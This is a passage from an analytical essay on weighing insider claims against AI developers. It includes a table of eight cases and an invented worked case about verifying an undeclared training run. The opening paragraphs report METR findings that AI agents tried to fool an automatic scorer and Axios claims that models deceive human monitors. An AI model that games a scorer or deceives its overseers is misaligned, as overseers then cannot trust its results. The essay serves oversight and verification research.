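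The critics are right about the terms, but the restrictions cast much more doubt on any reassuring conclusion than on the embarrassing findings. Those findings are credible because OpenAI had no obvious reason to let METR invent 700 attacking agents. If the report doesn't mention a problem, the problem may not have happened, it may have happened on 14 July, or the AI reviewer may have missed it.

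The report also provides some evidence against a broad version of the Axios sources' claim that advanced models invent cover stories for human monitors. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer. This does not refute the sources, who may have been describing newer models or different tests.

### Eight cases side by side

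The table groups the main claims by what outsiders can now establish. It omits METR's inquiry because that inquiry did not begin with an insider's claim.

| Claim | Access | Company's answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA was sentient (Lemoine, 2022) | Tested the chatbot himself | Google rejected it | Not testable |
| A letter warned OpenAI's board about Q* (2023) | Unnamed people, through Reuters | Reportedly acknowledged internally | Partly confirmed: the project existed, but sources disagree about the letter |
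| Microsoft tested early GPT-4 in India without approval (Kokotajlo, 2024) | Second-hand, from inside OpenAI | Microsoft denied it, then reversed itself | Confirmed |
| Managers proposed training Llama 4 on test questions (2025) | Self-described employee | Meta denied training on them | Denied without resolution |
| Huawei copied rivals' models for Pangu (2025) | Self-described employee, partly hearsay | Huawei denied it | Denied without resolution |
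| Gemini entered three companies' systems (2026) | The Journal's sources | Google confirmed it | Confirmed |
| AI companies are gambling with people's lives (Coxon, 2026) | Three years as a researcher | No direct answer | Not testable |
| Unreleased models are much stronger and too unsafe to release (Axios, 2026) | More than two dozen unnamed sources | General statements about safety | Partly confirmed: stronger models exist, but the danger remains a judgment |

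Both fully confirmed claims are about events, and the companies themselves confirmed them. This does not show that insiders are bad at judging danger. A company can check its records and admit to a test in India, but no record could prove that it is gambling with people's lives. Forecasts about the end of the decade cannot be checked yet, and a claim marked "not testable" may still be true.

These eight cases were chosen because they are well known or instructive, so they can't show how often AI insiders are right. Reporters discard many claims they can't support, and regulators receive others that never become public. If insiders brought reporters 1,000 claims, half of them true, and reporters published 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, about 83% of the published claims would be true.

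true claims published: 500 × 0.5 = 250

false claims published: 500 × 0.1 = 50

share of published claims that are true: 250 ÷ 300 = 83%

Insiders are right half the time, but someone who counted only published claims would conclude that they are right five times out of six. When an employee goes directly to a regulator, no reporter has screened the claim, so the lower figure would be the better starting point.

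## A worked allegation against an AI developer

In this invented case, an engineer takes her claim directly to the body that must judge it. Forty countries have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train an AI model without giving an international verifier 30 days' notice. Developers must also declare what they use their largest groups of chips for.

The engineer's employer rents 50,000 AI chips in one data centre from a cloud company, and she helps keep them running. The employer declared that it used the chips to answer customers' requests in June and to train a model in July, and that the training used too little computation to require notice. She says it used the chips in both months for a single secret training run. She supplies a log export listing two jobs, heron-1 in June and heron-2 in July, each on all 50,000 chips. She also supplies a chat thread in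 which a manager writes, "Keep heron off the sheet." A colleague tells the verifier that her story is true.

### What she saw and what she inferred

The allegation has four elements, and the verifier can't declare a breach unless it establishes all of them.

| Element | What the engineer saw | What she inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A secret run took place | Log entries for both jobs | That heron-1 was training and heron-2 continued it |
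| It exceeded the limit | The number of chips and the dates | How much computation the chips did |
| Nobody gave notice | The manager's message | That "the sheet" listed runs to report |
| The developer is responsible | Jobs on chips her employer rents | That her employer ordered them, not a customer |

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the most they could have done in 60 days is

50,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ = 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

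Real training runs fall well short of the maximum. Baker and colleagues give around 50% as a common figure, which would put this run at 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, over the limit. Below about 39%, the run would have stayed under it. The July job alone would have stayed under the limit even at 50%. Because the engineer knows only that the chips were busy in June, and not what they were doing, the accusation depends on something the engineer can't establish.

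The verifier can check the third element in its own register, which contains no notice from the developer or the cloud company, and none under another project name. Checking the fourth requires the contract and the record of who approved the jobs, neither of which the engineer has ever seen.

### Testing the witness and her files

Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about an undeclared run on a known group of chips: the researchers who work on it, the officials who order it, anyone who tampers with monitoring equipment, and the people who manage the chips. The engineer is in the last group. Her report that the jobs ran might rate F3 on the Admiralty scales, because she has no record as a source (F) but was well placed to see them (3). Her claim that the manager was hiding them from the verifier is closer to F6.

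The fact that other whistleblowers knew what they were talking about gives little reason to believe her. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it studied understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. But it covered only well-known people whose reports had succeeded, so the figure, like a list of defectors who proved right, leaves out those who were mistaken.

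A better test is to show her what the developer declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting an employee use a supervised computer to read the declarations relevant to her work. A representative of each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen. The engineer reads that heron-1 answered customers' requests, but says that her team had disconnected those chips from the customer service in May. This gives the verifier a specific contradiction to investigate.

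Her log export is a text file that anyone could have edited, with no hash or signature from the time. The verifier orders the developer to preserve its records, then asks for records of every job that year that used more than 10,000 chips. The request is broad so that it doesn't single out heron and thereby identify her. The server's copy of the log matches hers.

The full chat thread helps her less. Two messages later, someone asks which sheet he means, and the manager says the spreadsheet for planning next month's capacity. The register still shows that nobody gave notice, but the thread, though authentic, is no longer evidence that anyone meant to avoid giving it.

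The verifier asks the colleague how he knows about the run before telling him anything the engineer said. The colleague has read the same thread, and the engineer told him the rest over lunch in August. He may be honest, but his account comes from hers. He would have been a second source if he had copied the last saved version of the model from heron-1 into heron-2 himself.

There are many other people to ask. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who run the data centres. If the verifier interviews a large group, it should give everyone the same amount of time, so that a long meeting doesn't reveal who had something to say.

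The developer stands by its declaration. It says heron-1 served customers and heron-2 trained a new model from scratch, and the verifier can test both claims.

### Traces that the staff did not write

Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips alternate between heavy calculation and a lull in which they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so the likelihood ratio for a detection is about 96.

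In a real building the ratio would be lower, since other software can produce the same rhythm. If there were a 10% chance that some lawful job in June had produced it, the ratio would fall to about 9. A developer can sometimes disguise a training run. With the most effective method Kimpson and colleagues tried, 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day, but the developer would need 93% more computation to train an equally good model, which makes the method poorly suited to evading a limit on computation.

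The verifier would have needed a meter, installed before June, that took at least two readings a second. The verifier has only the building's ordinary electricity records, which can't show such a rhythm.

Sensors on individual chips raise another problem, because the verifier must first record what permitted work looks like and may need the developer's help to do it. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. When the recordings left out some kinds of permitted work, the alarm went off almost constantly during one of them, which made the mistake obvious. When the recordings included training, the system missed hidden training, and no false alarms on permitted work revealed the mistake. A clean result is therefore much less reassuring if the developer could have tampered with the recordings.

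Power use is also a poor guide to *how much* computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a meter could miss. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in its declared number format, a figure that can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would reduce this to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chips' clock speed, which no existing method can reliably establish. The strictest assumptions reduced it to 0.059.

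In the invented case, the developer would have had to hide work equal to about 27% of June's capacity to exceed the limit. If Kimpson and colleagues' figures held for a whole data centre, which they do not claim, the verifier could rule out that much hidden work only under the strictest assumptions.

Counting chip-hours could be more informative. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the developer keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier re-runs a sample to check it. The developer had 36 million chip-hours available in June, and at 50% efficiency the secret part of the run would have needed about 20 million of them. If the check showed that the declared customer work took 30 million, only 6 million would be left, and the accusation would probably be false. If the customer work took only 5 million, the developer would have to explain the other 31 million. But re-running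 the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The cloud company's bill is easier to get. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions financial intelligence as a way to detect chip rentals, but here everyone already knows about the rental, so the useful part of the bill is the data charges. A service that answers customers sends out data all day, but June's bill shows almost no outgoing data. It does show charges for storing a series of very large files, like those a training run would produce. The engineer has never seen the bill, and the developer can't alter the cloud company's copy.

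Those files are probably checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model that developers save so they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. They are the best evidence available because they bear on both disputed elements. If heron-2 had started from scratch, its first checkpoint would hold an almost untrained model with a step counter near zero, whereas the counter would already be in the millions if it continued heron-1. With the training data and code, the verifier could also resume training from heron-1's last checkpoint and check whether a short run produces heron-2's first checkpoint.

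Checkpoints also give a measure of computation that doesn't depend on guessing the chips' efficiency. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of pieces of text it has read, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters that has read 50 trillion pieces of text, the result is

6 × 400 billion × 50 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer may have deleted its checkpoints, as many companies routinely do to save space. Missing checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence of guilt unless the developer deleted them after the verifier ordered it to preserve records.

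### From 5% to a conclusion

Suppose the verifier puts the probability of a breach at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before the engineer comes forward. It assigns a single likelihood ratio of 8 to her testimony and her files together, because both came through her. It expects a bill like June's in 80% of real breaches and 4% of other cases, a ratio of 20.

the engineer alone: 1/19 × 8 = 8/19, a probability of about 30%

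with a second, independent account of equal strength: 8/19 × 8 = 64/19, about 77%

with a second account derived from the first: 8/19 × 1 = 8/19, still about 30%

with the bill: 8/19 × 20 = 160/19, about 89%

The colleague's lunch with the engineer makes the difference between 77% and 30%.

The 89% estimate is based on the assumption that whatever might have misled the engineer would not also have produced a misleading bill. But suppose heron-1 was a huge internal test of an existing model. Such a test would be lawful, occupy every chip, and send hardly any data to customers, so it could explain both her suspicion and the bill. If 30% of the innocent cases behind a report like hers involved such a job, and these jobs produced a bill like June's 80% of the time, the bill would be much weaker evidence.

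chance of the bill without a breach: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.27

The ratio falls from 20 to about 3, and the probability from 89% to about 56%. The table compares this with changes to the other inputs.

| Change to the calculation | Probability after the engineer and the bill |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Starting probability of 1% | 62% |
| Starting probability of 20% | 98% |
| Engineer's ratio of 3 | 76% |
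| Engineer's ratio of 16 | 94% |
| Bill's ratio of 5 | 68% |
| One lawful job could explain both | 56% |

Doubling the verifier's confidence in the engineer adds only about five percentage points, while one overlooked innocent explanation subtracts 33. The verifier should therefore spend most of its time finding out what else heron-1 could have been, even though people will want to argue about whether the engineer is honest. The starting probability matters nearly as much as the innocent explanations, and the verifier should write it down before hearing her, because it will be hard to choose fairly afterwards.

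### What each stage would justify

At 30% the verifier should open an inquiry, order the developer to preserve its records and ask for an explanation. It should not announce anything, because on these numbers the developer is probably innocent.

At 77%, or with the bill, the verifier can demand access to the checkpoints, the training code and the staff. Baker and colleagues set out steps for handling ambiguous evidence: requests for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the developer switch off its chips. Here the alleged run has finished, so switching them off would achieve little, and a temporary ban on releasing the model would make more sense.

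The verifier should wait for the checkpoints before finding a breach. If it requires a probability of at least 90%, the 89% estimate falls just short, and the possibility of an internal test makes that estimate too high anyway. The verifier also has to be sure of all four elements together. If it were 95% sure of each element, given that the earlier ones held, it would be only about 81% sure of the breach.

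Suppose the cloud company still has backup checkpoints, and they show that heron-2 continued heron-1. If the verifier would find such checkpoints in half of real breaches and in 1% of other cases, the likelihood ratio is 50. After allowing for the internal test, the probability of a breach rises to about 98%.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a developer's refusal of access as a violation in itself. Inspectors in nuclear cases may also presume that a refusal hides something worse. Punishing the refusal directly is safer, because the verifier can prove that the developer refused without having to guess why.

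### Could insiders' evidence ever be enough?

The best argument for accepting insider evidence alone is that there may be nothing else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and the remaining 4.5 million are more than enough for a hidden site. Criminal courts convict people on testimony, and if a finding against a developer always required a bill or a checkpoint, the developer could escape it by using a small site and deleting everything.

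Numbers seem to support this view too. Three independent witnesses with a ratio of 8 each would raise 5% to about 96%.

But people who learned of a project separately can still misunderstand it in the same way. Suppose each witness has a 40% chance of coming forward if the company committed a breach, and normally a 5% chance if it didn't, but 2% of innocent companies have a lawful project that their staff would mistake for a breach. Each witness at those companies would also have a 40% chance of coming forward.

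chance of all three accounts if there was a breach: 0.4³ = 0.064

chance of all three if there was not: 0.98 × 0.05³ + 0.02 × 0.4³ = 0.0014

The combined ratio is about 46 instead of 512, and the probability is 71% instead of 96%. Nobody knows whether 2% is the right figure, which is a reason for caution.

Testimony alone could reasonably support a finding that heron-1 was a training run if several people who had worked on different parts of it said so, and someone acting for the developer had questioned them. It could hardly support a finding that the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because nobody can observe the number of operations just by being present. Witnesses are therefore more useful for enforcing a ban on an act than a ban on a quantity. If the verifier takes a log from the developer's own server that records the model's size and how much text it was trained on, that might be enough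 to show the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, even though an insider pointed to the log.

### Wording the finding

If the checkpoints match, the verifier could publish something like this:

> The Agency finds that the developer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in June and July without giving the notice that the agreement requires. The cloud company's records and the model's checkpoints show that a single run lasted both months. The Agency estimates from the checkpoints that the run used between 1.1 and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer's contract and approval records show that it ordered the run, and the Agency's register contains no notice of the run. The developer says that it trained a new model in July. The Agency rejects this because the July job began from the last checkpoint of the June job. The Agency has not established who decided against giving notice, or whether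 that person knew that the run would exceed the limit. The Agency also received confidential information that helped it decide what to examine, but none of its conclusions depends on that information.

The last paragraph doesn't reveal whether the information came from an employee, a rival company or an intelligence service, how many people supplied it, or when. The finding doesn't quote the engineer's messages or mention the disconnected chips, which only her team knew about.

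Before publishing the final sentence, the verifier must make sure it is true, which it can do by repeating the calculation without the engineer's testimony. The bill and the checkpoints alone would raise the probability from 5% to about 98%, so the finding doesn't depend on her. If it did, the verifier would have to admit that it relied on confidential testimony. It should get her consent first, because that admission could help her employer identify her.

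If the developer had destroyed the checkpoints after receiving the order to preserve them, the verifier would need a narrower finding, like the one the IAEA's Board made about Iran's cooperation in 2025:

> The Agency has not established whether the developer exceeded the limit. It finds that the developer violated the agreement by destroying records the Agency had ordered it to keep.
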